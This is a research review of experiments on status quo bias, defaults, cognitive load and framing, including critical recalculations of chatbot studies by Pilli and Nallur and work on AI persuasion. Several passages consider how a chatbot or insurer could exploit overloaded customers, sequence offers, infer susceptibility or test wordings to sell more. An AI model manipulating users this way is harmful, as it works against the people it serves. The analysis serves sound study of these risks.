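Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in business school. In the budget problem, a road safety commission divides its money between safer cars and safer highways. Some students chose among four ways to split the money. Others read that the commission currently spent about 70% on cars and 30% on highways, and chose whether to keep that split or move some of the money. Other versions presented each of the remaining splits as the current one. The job problem had the same design, with jobs at four colleges, and in all but one version the participant already worked at one of them.

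| Share choosing the option | It is current | Nothing is current | Another option is current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget: 70% cars, 30% highways | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| Budget: 60% cars, 40% highways | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| Budget: 50% cars, 50% highways | 32% | 21% | 24% |
| Budget: 30% cars, 70% highways | 54% | 39% | 28% |
| Job: East Coast | 65% | 52% | 29% |
| Job: West Coast, first college | 12% | 2% | 8% |
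| Job: West Coast, second college | 66% | 39% | 40% |
| Job: Midwest | 15% | 7% | 9% |

On average, the share of participants who chose an option was about 25 percentage points higher when it was the status quo than when another option was. In the job problem, the difference was 18 points. Most students later accepted that the pattern existed but doubted that they had shown it themselves.

Two equations summarise the results across all six problems of this kind:

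share when current = 0.17 + 0.83 × share when nothing is current

share when another option is current = 0.83 × share when nothing is current

If a quarter of people would choose an option from a neutral list, about 38% therefore choose it when it is the status quo and 21% when another option is. It's as if 17% of people took the status quo, whatever it was, and the rest chose as they would from a neutral list.

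Some cells of the table are based on about 20 students, and the original tests had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size they found. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, therefore repeated four of the problems online with two groups of 311 and 316 Americans. Participants had to answer questions about the scenario, including which option was current, before choosing.

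The budget problem replicated both times. The smallest effect for any split was a Cohen's *h* of 0.44, which is the difference between a 25% share and a 46% share. The job problem also replicated, with effects from 0.27 to 0.75, as did a problem about investing an inheritance, with smaller effects (0.16 to 0.47). The fourth problem, about the colour of a new car, showed little or no bias. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people know which colours they like, and that a colour the dealer happened to offer two days earlier hardly counts as a status quo. They couldn't test either explanation, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser had also found that the bias was weaker when preferences were stronger. The bias may therefore be stronger for choices such as an insurance excess, where few people have a strong preference.

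In both problems, people may have good reasons to keep the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser conceded that a student could assume the commission had chosen its current split with some care. Someone imagining a college job may also think about friends and moving house, which the description doesn't mention.

### What each explanation implies about load

Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. A customer comparing their plan with one that has a lower premium and a higher excess would mind the higher excess more than they valued the lower premium, so they would keep their plan. Load should strengthen this bias if the reaction to the loss is immediate and deliberation tempers it. But load also makes it harder to compare the plans feature by feature, which the customer has to do to notice the loss. Loss aversion therefore predicts a stronger bias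 under load only with a further assumption about how quickly it acts. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the budget problem produced a clear bias without describing anything as a gain or a loss.

The same uncertainty applies to regret. People tend to regret a bad outcome more when they caused it by acting than when they let it happen. This gives them a reason to leave things alone, but only if they imagine the bad outcome first.

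The prediction is clearer if people keep the status quo to save effort. Keeping the current plan takes one word, while rejecting it means studying the others. A sensible person will study them only if the expected gain is greater than the effort, and load increases the effort. Load should therefore make more people keep their current plan, though it shouldn't affect those who already thought the others weren't worth studying.

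A default can also work as advice, because people may assume that whoever preset an option thinks it suits most customers. Load could make them rely on this advice more, because they have less capacity to judge for themselves. It could also stop them from thinking about who set the default and why. A customer who doesn't think about why an insurer preset an option may not treat it as advice, but also won't become suspicious of the insurer's motives.

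The last explanation is that people keep the status quo because they don't notice or consider the alternatives. If load narrows attention, it should strengthen this bias. *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias* (Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu, 2016) discusses an experiment by Geng that recorded what people examined on a screen. They looked at the status quo more often and for longer than at other options.

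So load should strengthen the bias if the bias comes from saving effort or overlooking alternatives, but it could strengthen or weaken a bias that comes from loss aversion, regret or advice. All these predictions assume that people without load would use their spare capacity to think about the choice.

A 2019 meta-analysis of default effects found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. The effect depended on whether the default looked like a recommendation and whether people already felt they owned the default option, but not on how much effort it took to opt out. This is weak evidence against the idea that people keep defaults to save effort. It is weak because the researchers had to judge after the fact which explanation applied to each study.

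### A model of overlooked alternatives

Dean and colleagues give a formal account of how attention produces status quo bias. A person has a ranking of the options, a set *A*(*S*) of the options they notice in a menu *S*, and a set *Q*(*x*) of the options they are willing to consider when *x* is the status quo. They always notice the status quo itself. Their choice is

the highest-ranked option in (*A*(*S*) ∪ {*x*}) ∩ *Q*(*x*)

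which means the best option that they both notice and are willing to consider. The one restriction on attention is that anything a person notices in a long menu they also notice in a shorter one.

Dean and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who prefers full insurance cover to basic cover, and basic cover to none. If the customer has no insurance, they aren't willing to go straight to full cover, and if they see all three options at once, they overlook the basic one.

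| On offer | Status quo | Noticed | Willing to consider | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic | None | None, basic | None, basic | Basic |
| None, full | None | None, full | None, basic | None |
| None, basic, full | None | None, full | None, basic | None |
| None, basic, full | Basic | All three | All three | Full |

This customer stays uninsured if a seller offers every plan at once, but buys full cover if the seller offers basic cover first and full cover later. Dean and colleagues imagine a government using this sequence to get people insured. A chatbot that introduces plans one at a time could also use it, which could help or harm the customer.

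The model deals with the number of options, not load, but it's easy to extend. Suppose load makes people notice fewer alternatives and changes nothing else. Anyone who would keep the current plan without load will still keep it, because load only hides alternatives they would have rejected. Some people who would have switched will now stay because they don't notice the alternative they would have chosen.

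We can calculate the effect for two plans if we assume that some customers overlook the alternative to their current plan. Let *p* be the share of customers who notice the alternative and *q* the share who prefer plan A, and assume that noticing doesn't depend on preference. Customers who notice the alternative choose the plan they prefer, and the rest keep the one they have.

A's share when A is current = *pq* + (1 − *p*)

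A's share when B is current = *pq*

bias = 1 − *p*

If load cuts the share who notice the alternative from 90% to 70%, the bias grows from 10 percentage points to 30. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's two equations have this form, with *p*, the share who notice, equal to 0.83. That is consistent with 17% of their students never having considered the alternatives, but the equations would be the same if 17% had taken the status quo as advice.

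Dean and colleagues tested how longer menus affect choices between lotteries, with real money at stake. Participants first picked a lottery from a set in which one was clearly the best, and that lottery became their status quo. They then chose whether to keep it or swap it, once with a single alternative available and once with that alternative plus 18 others, each plainly worse than either the status quo or the first alternative. Of 66 people, 19 kept the status quo only when the menu was long, and 4 did so only when it was short. If people had been choosing at random between the status quo and the first alternative, those numbers should have been about equal. Adding bad options therefore made people more likely to keep the status quo, as the model predicts. However, choosing from a long menu is a different burden from holding information in memory.

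### Accepting a default while remembering dots

Van Gestel, Adriaanse and de Ridder (2020), in *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?*, tested the effect of memory load directly. They asked 840 people in Britain to imagine renting a newly built flat. The landlord offered 14 green fittings, such as a smart thermostat and solar-powered outdoor lights, each of which would change the rent by £2 to £8 a month. Half of the participants started with no fittings included in the rent and could tick the ones they wanted. The other half started with all 14 included and could remove any they didn't want. The preset list was therefore both the status quo and the default.

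Before choosing, participants saw a pattern of dots in a four-by-four grid for 1.6 seconds and had to reproduce it afterward. Half saw four dots in a straight line, and half saw five dots that were mostly scattered. On a seven-point difficulty scale, the scattered dots were rated 4.1 and the line 1.6.

People who started with all the fittings ended up with 11.75 on average, and people who started with none ended up with 5.60. Starting with all of them raised the average by about six fittings, or roughly two standard deviations, which is far more than in most experiments on defaults. Cognitive load left this difference almost exactly the same. Given the spread of the answers, the margin of error is about 0.8 fittings, so the experiment rules out load increasing the default effect by more than about an eighth.

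Van Gestel and colleagues had predicted this result because they thought people usually accept a default without much deliberation, so blocking deliberation would make no difference. They also tested whether two groups were practically the same and found that they were. But this test included only the people who started with everything, and it can't replace a comparison of the default effect at both levels of load.

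The gap between the two lists did not grow under load, as it would have if load had made people overlook some of the fittings and so leave them as they were. But every fitting was on the page with its price, so there was little to overlook. When a chatbot asks "Shall I keep your current plan?", the user sees the alternatives only after further questions.

The load may also have been too light, since remembering dots had only modest effects in the experiment by Deck and colleagues. The comparison group also had to remember dots, though easy ones. People who started with all 14 fittings kept nearly 12, which left little room for an increase, but the experiment was large enough to detect an increase of one fitting.

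Van Gestel and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment that tested defaults while limiting how much people could think. In that experiment, by Gärtner, people divided money between themselves and someone else, and time pressure had no additional effect when there was a default.

Van Gestel and colleagues also told half of another 372 people to think carefully about the fittings and be ready to give at least three reasons for their choice. They expected this to weaken the effect of the default, but it only lowered the number of fittings people chose overall, from an average of 8.8 to 7.8. People who started with all the fittings chose 11.1 on average, compared with 5.5 for those who started with none. So telling customers to think carefully may make them more frugal without reducing the influence of the default.

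The kind of thinking seems to matter. In a 2016 study by Steffel and colleagues, which used a similar list of fittings, asking people to state their preferences before choosing weakened the default effect, but making them wait longer did not. An insurance customer might therefore be better protected by saying what they need before the chatbot shows them their current plan than by getting an extra minute to think.

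Van Gestel and colleagues note that people ticked 5.6 boxes when the list started with none ticked but unticked only 2.25 when it started with all of them ticked, although ticking and unticking take the same effort. They take this as evidence that people stayed near the default because they were reluctant to give up what they had, not because they were saving effort. That inference isn't safe. If people would have chosen 8.7 fittings without a default, and each default shifted their choice towards it by about 3, the figures would be the same.

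Van Gestel and colleagues imposed a temporary cognitive load and did not compare people with different cognitive capacities. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that people with less capacity are no more vulnerable to defaults than others.

### When a default helps an overloaded person

There is no correct number of green fittings, so we can't say whether those participants chose well. *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Default Nudges on Decision‐Making* (2026) reports an online experiment on auditing, the checking of a company's accounts, where some answers are better than others. Participants judged audit evidence while remembering dots. The load slowed their answers but didn't otherwise change them. Under load, a preselected answer made participants faster, and it made them more accurate when it matched the most probable answer and less accurate when it didn't.

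The experiment shows that defaults can move the judgements of people under load in either direction. It doesn't show that load made the defaults more powerful, since a preselected answer may also sway people who have nothing to remember. The result is still encouraging for a business that profits from a bad default, because overloaded customers don't automatically become wary of the default.

Defaults can also reduce load. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024), participants divided 60 seconds per round between two tasks. In one, they earned €0.30 for finding the largest of five sums, with one answer already selected. In the other, they looked for ten matching pairs of cards and earned €0.03 a pair. Participants knew how likely the preselected answer was to be correct, and it was correct more often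 in one condition than in the others.

With the better defaults, people spent 26% less time on the sums and did 18% better at them. They also did 22% better at the card game, because they had more time for it. Making the sums easier had similar benefits.

Accepting a default can thus be a sensible use of limited attention, and the less capacity a person has, the less reliable the default needs to be. Suppose working out the sums takes 25 seconds, in which a person could find five pairs of cards worth €0.15 in total. Someone who is certain to get the sums right earns €0.30 by doing them. Leaving the default in place earns €0.15 from the cards, plus €0.30 if the default is correct, so it earns more on average if the default is right more than half the time. For someone who gets only 80% of the sums right, leaving the default earns more on average if it is right more than 30% of the time.

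Altmann and colleagues found that participants with the least mental capacity for the tasks depended most on the quality of the default. In the bottom quarter by capacity, 89% of the extra earnings from better defaults came from the sums. In the top quarter only 3% did, because those people already did the sums well and gained almost entirely from having more time for the cards. A bad default would therefore probably do the most direct harm to people with little capacity to spare.

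Removing defaults has drawbacks too. Altmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which reminders and requirements to make an active choice drew attention away from other tasks. A tired customer may make worse decisions about insurance if a chatbot makes them choose every part from scratch than if it presets a reasonable plan.

This complicates the claim that defaults exploit cognitive load. Even if an experiment found that people under load keep the default more often, keeping it might be the right choice for them. To show exploitation, the experiment would have to use a default that people would reject without the load, and find that load makes them less likely to reject it. The experiment with green fittings showed no sign of this effect. So, as with decoys, an insurer with a bad default may gain little by overloading its customers.

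Asking customers whether they are happy wouldn't reveal the problem. In the experiment with green fittings, people who started with all the fittings were slightly more satisfied with their choice than those who started with none (5.8 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale), even though their six extra fittings would have added between £12 and £49 to the monthly rent.

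## What experiments with chatbots have found

Stephen Pilli and Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin have run the most direct test of whether overloaded chatbot users are easier to influence. In their main study, 1,648 people had either an easy or a demanding chat with a bot, which then asked them to make a choice. Pilli and Nallur reported that the demanding chat strengthened two of three framing effects and none of three status quo biases. But the formula they used made their margins of error about half the right size. With the right formula, none of the six changes is statistically significant, though large changes remain possible.

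Earlier experiments had shown that chatbots can influence people, but they had not shown whether the preceding conversation matters. In one experiment described by Pilli and Nallur, conversational agents and robots influenced children's choices in a money-sharing game more than humans did. In another, chatbots and robots changed opinions about the environment more effectively than people did. A third found that users asked more questions and thought for longer when a chatbot left its answers open-ended, so a conversation can also encourage deliberation.

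### A demanding chat followed by a choice

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The chatbot followed a script and ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The easy chat had six short yes-or-no questions. The demanding one began with the same kind of questions and then described four artists, properties, banks or other items in terms of one another.

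| Property | The chatbot's description | What it works out to |
|---|---|---|
| First | Three bedrooms, 2,000 square feet, four stars | 3 bedrooms, 2,000 sq ft, 4 stars |
| Second | Twice as many bedrooms, same size and rating | 6 bedrooms, 2,000 sq ft, 4 stars |
| Third | As many bedrooms as the second, half the size of the first, same rating as the first | 6 bedrooms, 1,000 sq ft, 4 stars |
| Fourth | As many bedrooms as the second, same size as the third, one star fewer than the first | 6 bedrooms, 1,000 sq ft, 3 stars |

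At each step, the chatbot asked which property the participant preferred and why. Participants then had to remember the fourth one.

Participants rated the demanding chat about one standard deviation higher for mental demand and found it more frustrating. Because it was longer as well as harder, the comparison can't separate the effects of load from those of tiredness or boredom. It also can't show whether the sums or the memory task mattered more, since nobody did only one of them.

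Each participant then faced one of six choice problems. In the risky-choice problem, 100 people are stranded in a tunnel after a traffic accident, and the participant plays an official who must choose between two plans.

| Wording | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 25 people will be saved | 1/4 chance of saving all 100, 3/4 chance of saving nobody |
| Deaths | 75 people will die | 1/4 chance that nobody will die, 3/4 chance that all 100 will die |

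The attribute problem offered two restaurants reached by bus, one five miles away and rated 6/10, the other nine miles away and rated 7/10. Some participants saw the distances in miles, while others saw them as travel times of 12 and 22 minutes.

In the goal problem, participants chose between a car and public transport for a ten-mile trip. Half of them also read a note about how much carbon dioxide commuters save by switching to public transport. The note added a reason to choose public transport instead of describing the same options differently, so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. The note also wrongly gave the saving as around 9 kg a day, or more than 21,700 kg a year. Saving 9 kg a day for a year comes to only about 3,300 kg.

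The three status quo problems were two-option versions of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's budget, investment and job problems. No participant saw more than one version of a problem, so they couldn't compare wordings, as participants in most of the laboratory studies of load and framing could.

### The reported results

The table gives the size of each bias as Cohen's *h*. For shares near 50%, an *h* of 0.2 is a difference of about ten percentage points.

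| Problem | After the easy chat | After the demanding chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice (tunnel) | 0.205 | 0.730 | +0.525 |
| Goal framing (travel) | 0.225 | 0.567 | +0.342 |
| Attribute framing (restaurants) | 0.291 | 0.135 | −0.156 |
| Budget | 0.779 | 0.794 | +0.015 |
| Investment | 0.082 | 0.043 | −0.039 |
| Jobs | 0.463 | 0.577 | +0.114 |

Pilli and Nallur write in their abstract that cognitive load significantly increased "the effect of the biases", though selectively. In their results, they report an increase only for the tunnel and travel problems, and conclude that load doesn't affect status quo bias.

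The percentages behind the two reported increases show quite different patterns. These percentages can be calculated from the published effect sizes and the paper's figures on how often a language model correctly guessed people's choices.

| Share of participants | After the easy chat | After the demanding chat |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel: chose the certain plan, lives-saved wording | 47% | 64% |
| Tunnel: chose the certain plan, deaths wording | 36% | 27% |
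| Travel: chose public transport, with the note | 48% | 39% |
| Travel: chose public transport, without the note | 36% | 14% |

In the tunnel problem, the average across the two wordings barely changed, but the gap between them grew from 10 points to 36. We would expect this if load made people more sensitive to wording.

In the travel problem, the gap between people who read the note and people who didn't grew from 11 points after the easy chat to 25 after the demanding one. But fewer people chose public transport after the demanding chat whether or not they had read the note, so the larger gap doesn't mean the note persuaded more people. Across both groups, the share choosing public transport fell by about 16 points, with a margin of error of 14, so the data show a general shift towards the car more clearly than a change in the note's effect. The group that had the demanding chat without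 the note chose public transport least. They were also about eight years younger on average than those who read the note after the same chat, so chance differences between the groups may have contributed to the result.

### A mistake in the margins of error

The recalculated figures below are not Pilli and Nallur's own. They use the published effect sizes and group sizes.

If *n* people are in a group and a share *p* of them choose an option, the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Using 2 arcsin √*p* instead of *p* makes the variance roughly 1/*n*, whatever the share. Cohen's *h* is the difference between two such numbers, so their variances add up:

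standard error of *h* = √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The published intervals match 1/√(*n*₁ + *n*₂) instead. With 44 people in each group, this gives a standard error of 0.11, while the right formula gives 0.21. The smaller figure is impossible for two separate groups, because each group's number has a standard error of 0.15 and the difference between them can't be more certain than either number.

The researchers' other figures confirm the mistake. For the tunnel problem after the easy chat, the published interval runs from −0.001 to 0.410. An interval that barely includes zero should come with a *p*-value just above 0.05, but the paper gives 0.392. The correct interval is about −0.21 to 0.62. A follow-up paper, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, gives two intervals for the same budget result, the correct one (0.43 to 1.15) in one table and an incorrect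 one (0.60 to 0.96) in another.

The error also affects the comparison between the easy and demanding chats. In the next table, *z* is the change in a bias divided by the standard error of that change. Researchers usually call a result significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| Change in the bias | Published *z* | Corrected *z* | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 3.53 | 1.75 | −0.06 to 1.11 |
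| Travel | 2.29 | 1.13 | −0.25 to 0.93 |
| Restaurants | −1.10 | −0.54 | −0.72 to 0.41 |
| Budget | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.49 to 0.52 |
| Investment | −0.29 | −0.14 | −0.57 to 0.49 |
| Jobs | 0.88 | 0.44 | −0.40 to 0.63 |

The tunnel result is still suggestive, but it was the largest of six effects. If load changed nothing, at least one of six comparisons would be this far from zero about 40% of the time. The average increase across the three framing problems is 0.24, with a margin of error of 0.34.

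There is stronger evidence for the biases than for the changes in them. With the right formula, the tunnel and travel effects are still statistically significant after the demanding chat but not after the easy one. That contrast alone doesn't show that the demanding chat changed the biases.

The study was too small to measure changes in bias well. Pilli and Nallur planned for at least 42 people in each group, which is about enough to detect a bias of 0.6 after one kind of chat. A change in the bias between chats would have to be about 0.84 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For example, a framing effect of ten percentage points would have to grow to about 50 points, as large as the effect in Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem. If load really did add 0.525 to the tunnel effect, a study of this size would detect the increase only about 40% of the time. An 80%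 chance would require about 114 people per group.

The small groups also weaken the conclusion that load doesn't affect status quo bias. For the budget problem, the margin of error on the change is about 0.5, so load could have raised or lowered the bias by more than half. Across the three status quo problems, the average change is below 0.1, with a margin of error of 0.3. The average changes for framing and status quo bias differ by less than their margin of error, so the data don't show that load affects framing but not status quo bias.

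Pilli and Nallur say their framing result is consistent with earlier trials, citing experiments by Whitney and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues. Neither experiment supports the claim, because load did not enlarge the framing effect in Whitney's and Bogdanov's imposed no load. The letter experiment by Hinson and colleagues would have been better support, though it has problems of its own.

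### Three papers, but not three samples

The researchers had already reported on the status quo problems in 2025, based on 756 participants. The table compares the size of the biases in that report and the 2026 paper.

| Problem | 2025, easy | 2025, demanding | 2026, easy | 2026, demanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Investment | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Jobs | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

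In 2025, all three biases were larger after the demanding chat, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Pilli and Nallur interpreted the pattern as a consistent movement towards their hypothesis, though three changes would all be increases by chance one time in eight. The largest increase, for the investment problem, had disappeared by 2026.

The paper reported stronger evidence in the budget problem because the confidence interval included zero after the easy chat but not after the demanding one. However, the intervals reported for this problem were too wide. The interval after the easy chat ran from −0.13 to 1.58, which is inconsistent with its *p*-value of 0.002. The correct interval is about 0.29 to 1.15, which also excludes zero.

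Many of the same people were very probably in both the 2025 and 2026 samples, so the 2026 paper isn't an independent replication. The two papers have the same preregistration (a public record of the plan made in advance) and the same ethics approval number. In every group, at least as many people chose each option in 2026 as in 2025, which is what would happen if the researchers had added new participants to the 2025 sample.

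*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, the follow-up from February 2026, rejects the hypothesis that a demanding chat strengthens status quo bias. It uses the same 1,100 participants as the status quo part of the main study, and its statistical models adjust for their age, sex, country and familiarity with the subject of the chat.

Its table for the job problem seems to have two rows swapped. When the other college was the current job, the table shows 53% choosing the East Coast college after the easy chat and 57% after the demanding one, but only 47% and 43% reproduce the paper's effect sizes. If those figures are right, making the East Coast job the current one raised its share from 47% to 70% after the easy chat and from 43% to 71% after the demanding one.

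The groups for the investment problem were also badly unbalanced by sex. After the easy chat, women made up 45 of the 58 people whose current investment was moderate-risk, but only 10 of the 54 whose current investment was high-risk. Random assignment would almost never produce such a gap. If men and women differ in how much risk they accept, the choices in these groups could differ for reasons unrelated to status quo bias. The adjustment for sex helps, but whatever caused the imbalance may have made the groups differ in other ways too.

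### A chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade

In these experiments, the chatbot framed a choice or presented one option as the current one, but it didn't try to persuade participants. It didn't recommend an option, answer objections or adapt when someone hesitated. In the status quo problems, participants had to reply before the chat could continue, so no option took effect if they did nothing. The results therefore apply more to current options than to defaults.

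The load was also artificial. Pilli and Nallur separated the subject of the chat from the subject of the choice, so that what people had just learned about music, for example, wouldn't affect their choice about the tunnel. In the insurance example, by contrast, the facts that burden the customer also help them decide, so forty minutes of comparing policies might leave them tired but well informed.

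The chats were also short. In the 2025 study, the whole session, including the questionnaires, took about ten minutes on average. Participants didn't have long, free-ranging conversations or the chance to come to trust the chatbot, or get annoyed with it, over several days.

Participants received the same pay whichever plan, job or restaurant they chose, and their choices had no other consequences, so they had little reason to think harder when the choice was difficult. Real stakes could make people resist framing, but they could also make the choice more stressful and add to their cognitive load.

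The results may leave out some of the people most affected by load. The researchers excluded 40 people from the status quo study because they couldn't recall the scenario correctly. This is a sensible attention check, but some people may have failed it because the demanding chat overloaded them, which is the effect the study was meant to investigate.

The simple choices could also have hidden an effect. Pilli and Nallur suspect that load made no difference to status quo bias because participants had only two options, which they could easily compare. If load works by making people overlook alternatives, it would have little effect on a choice between two. An experiment that showed participants a dozen insurance plans one after another would be a better test, though it would also have to separate the effect of load from that of the number of options.

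### Can a language model tell who is susceptible?

A chatbot could use cognitive load more effectively if it could recognise when a particular user was easy to influence. Pilli and Nallur tested part of this ability by asking language models to predict each participant's choice. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the participant's demographic details and the chat up to the moment of choice, then told it to answer as a participant in the study. For comparison, they also tested it with the choice problem alone, and with the problem and demographic details but no chat.

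The last column of the table is also a recalculation. It shows how often someone would be right if they guessed the most common answer for every participant.

| Problem | Problem only | With demographics | With demographics and chat | Most popular answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 52% | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| Restaurants | 47% | 48% | 48% | 53% |
| Travel | 34% | 47% | 63% | 66% |
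| Budget | 72% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| Investment | 28% | 62% | 76% | 76% |
| Jobs | 61% | 56% | 53% | 59% |

The chat appears to have helped the model a lot with the travel and investment problems, but the model mainly switched from an unpopular answer to a popular one. In the travel problem, for example, 38 of the 44 people who had the demanding chat and saw no note chose the car. The model predicted public transport for all 44 when it had only the problem, and the car for all 44 when it also had the chat. Its accuracy rose from 14% to 86% without it distinguishing between any of them.

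The tunnel problem is the only one where the model given the chat predicted answers better than always guessing the most popular one, and it did so without learning anything about individuals. A rule that predicted the certain plan for everyone who read about lives saved, and the gamble for everyone who read about deaths, would have been right 62% of the time.

The researchers then replaced the participants' replies with random text. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests the model relied on the choice problem and the script, not on what people had said. In the follow-up, GPT-4.1's best score for the status quo problems was 68%, and random replies again made little difference. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* attributes this partly to the short chats, which contained few clues about individuals.

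These results don't support Pilli and Nallur's warning that language models can already infer a person's susceptibility from earlier dialogue and demographics. But they are weak evidence about what current systems could do. GPT-4.1 is no longer among the strongest models, and a commercial assistant may have months of conversations with a user instead of a few one-word answers.

Predicting a choice is also different from predicting susceptibility. Someone who picks the certain plan after reading about lives saved may have been swayed by the wording, or may have picked it either way. Researchers can't tell which, because each participant saw only one wording. A model could therefore predict every choice in the study correctly without identifying anyone the wording had influenced.

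The models were also poor substitutes for groups of people. With the plainest instructions, GPT-4.1 produced tunnel framing effects of 1.77 after the easy chat and 2.45 after the demanding one, far above the human figures of 0.205 and 0.730. When the researchers told it to be highly susceptible to biases, it showed a strong status quo bias even in the investment problem, where people showed none. A company that tested wordings on simulated customers could badly misjudge their effect on real customers.

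Pilli and Nallur nevertheless saw signs that GPT-4.1 could reproduce the way load changed people's biases. When the model was told to be susceptible, the changes in its biases across the six problems had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human changes (*p* = 0.07). But they tested seven models with three sets of instructions each, so one or two correlations this strong could easily arise by chance. GPT-5 had an equally strong negative correlation. The estimates of the human changes were also too imprecise to be a good standard for the models.

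A chatbot might instead look for signs of load during the conversation, such as slow replies. Participants took 24 to 28 seconds on average to reply in the demanding chat, compared with 13 to 15 seconds in the easy one. But the demanding chat asked them to explain their preferences, and these longer replies took longer to write. A customer might also reply slowly because they have stepped away.

A company may not need to identify susceptible people, because it knows when its chatbot has just asked something complicated and can randomly vary the timing and wording of an offer to find which combination sells best. With about 20,000 customers in each of four groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of two percentage points in a framing effect.

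## Does distraction or too much information weaken resistance to arguments?

Chatbots persuade people most when they make many factual claims quickly. In one large experiment, an AI lost its advantage over expert debaters when researchers limited it to short, slow messages. Researchers can't tell from the experiments so far whether dense messages overload people, so that they don't think of objections, or give them more reasons to change their minds.

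Researchers studying framing and defaults examined whether load changes how people choose between options, but load could also change how people respond to arguments. Suppose the insurance chatbot argues for a more expensive plan that covers accidental damage. Given time to think, a customer might object that they have never broken anything worth claiming for, but they may not think of this while trying to remember three earlier quotations.

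### Counterarguing and the two routes to persuasion

Counterarguing means objecting to a message, silently or openly, while receiving it. People often do this when information contradicts a strong belief, and it can shrink, cancel or even reverse the message's effect (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*). Anything that interferes with counterarguing should therefore make people easier to persuade.

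But people also need attention to see that an argument is good. The elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory of persuasion, covers both possibilities. Elaboration is how much a person thinks about a message. People who take the central route think hard about the substance and come up with questions and objections. Those who take the peripheral route pay little attention and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker sounds like an expert. The route depends on people's motivation and ability to think about the message, and distraction reduces that ability. According to the theory, the central route also produces larger and longer-lasting changes in opinion.

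If distraction suppresses thoughts of every kind, it should help weak arguments and harm strong ones. A simple formula shows why:

change in opinion = effect of cues + attention × (agreeing thoughts − objections)

Suppose cues are worth 1 point. With full attention, a strong argument prompts three agreeing thoughts and one objection, while a weak one prompts one agreeing thought and three objections.

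| Attention | Strong argument | Weak argument |
|---|---|---|
| Full (1) | +3 | −1 |
| Half (0.5) | +2 | 0 |
| None (0) | +1 | +1 |

To learn how distraction affects persuasion, researchers have to vary the strength of the argument. Distraction would appear to make people easier to persuade in an experiment that used only a weak argument, and harder to persuade in one that used only a strong argument. Because distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive, an insurer with a good case for its more expensive plan should want its customers to be alert.

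A chatbot's own messages can be a source of distraction. A reply with six statistics contains more reasons than a reply with two, but it also takes more effort to evaluate. When people find the longer reply more convincing, the cause could be either the additional reasons or the additional effort.

### People argue less when they think they are talking to an AI

People may also fail to counterargue because they see no point in it. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant, and others believed they were talking to an AI. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial opinion.

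Participants who believed their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They expressed less open disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its opinions as fixed or hard-coded. Tomaino thinks people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they don't bother to argue with a partner they can't persuade. Arguing normally leads people to find new reasons for what they already believe, which those who don't argue miss.

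The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer. Tomaino gives no effect sizes in this account, so it's unclear how much persuasion the missing arguments explain.

People can object silently to a message they can't answer, so if the AI label had mainly reduced silent objections, it should have made one-way messages more persuasive too. It didn't, so the label seems to matter because of what people type, or what they think of while typing.

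Tormala and Lu have a different explanation. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that they found people more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI, because people considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. This fits the finding in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive. But a source that seems well informed and unbiased should also be more persuasive in a one-way message, where Tomaino found no advantage.

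None of this requires cognitive load. If the insurance customer already thinks arguing with a chatbot is pointless, they will raise few objections anyway, so tiring them out makes little difference. Load would matter more for a customer who wants to argue.

### More claims, more persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of AI persuasion, with 76,977 participants in Britain. Each participant talked about politics with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers gave the model one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to concentrate on facts and evidence.

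A model told to use facts moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, which is 27% more than the 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its plausible range is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers also randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, so the factual conversations may have differed in other ways.

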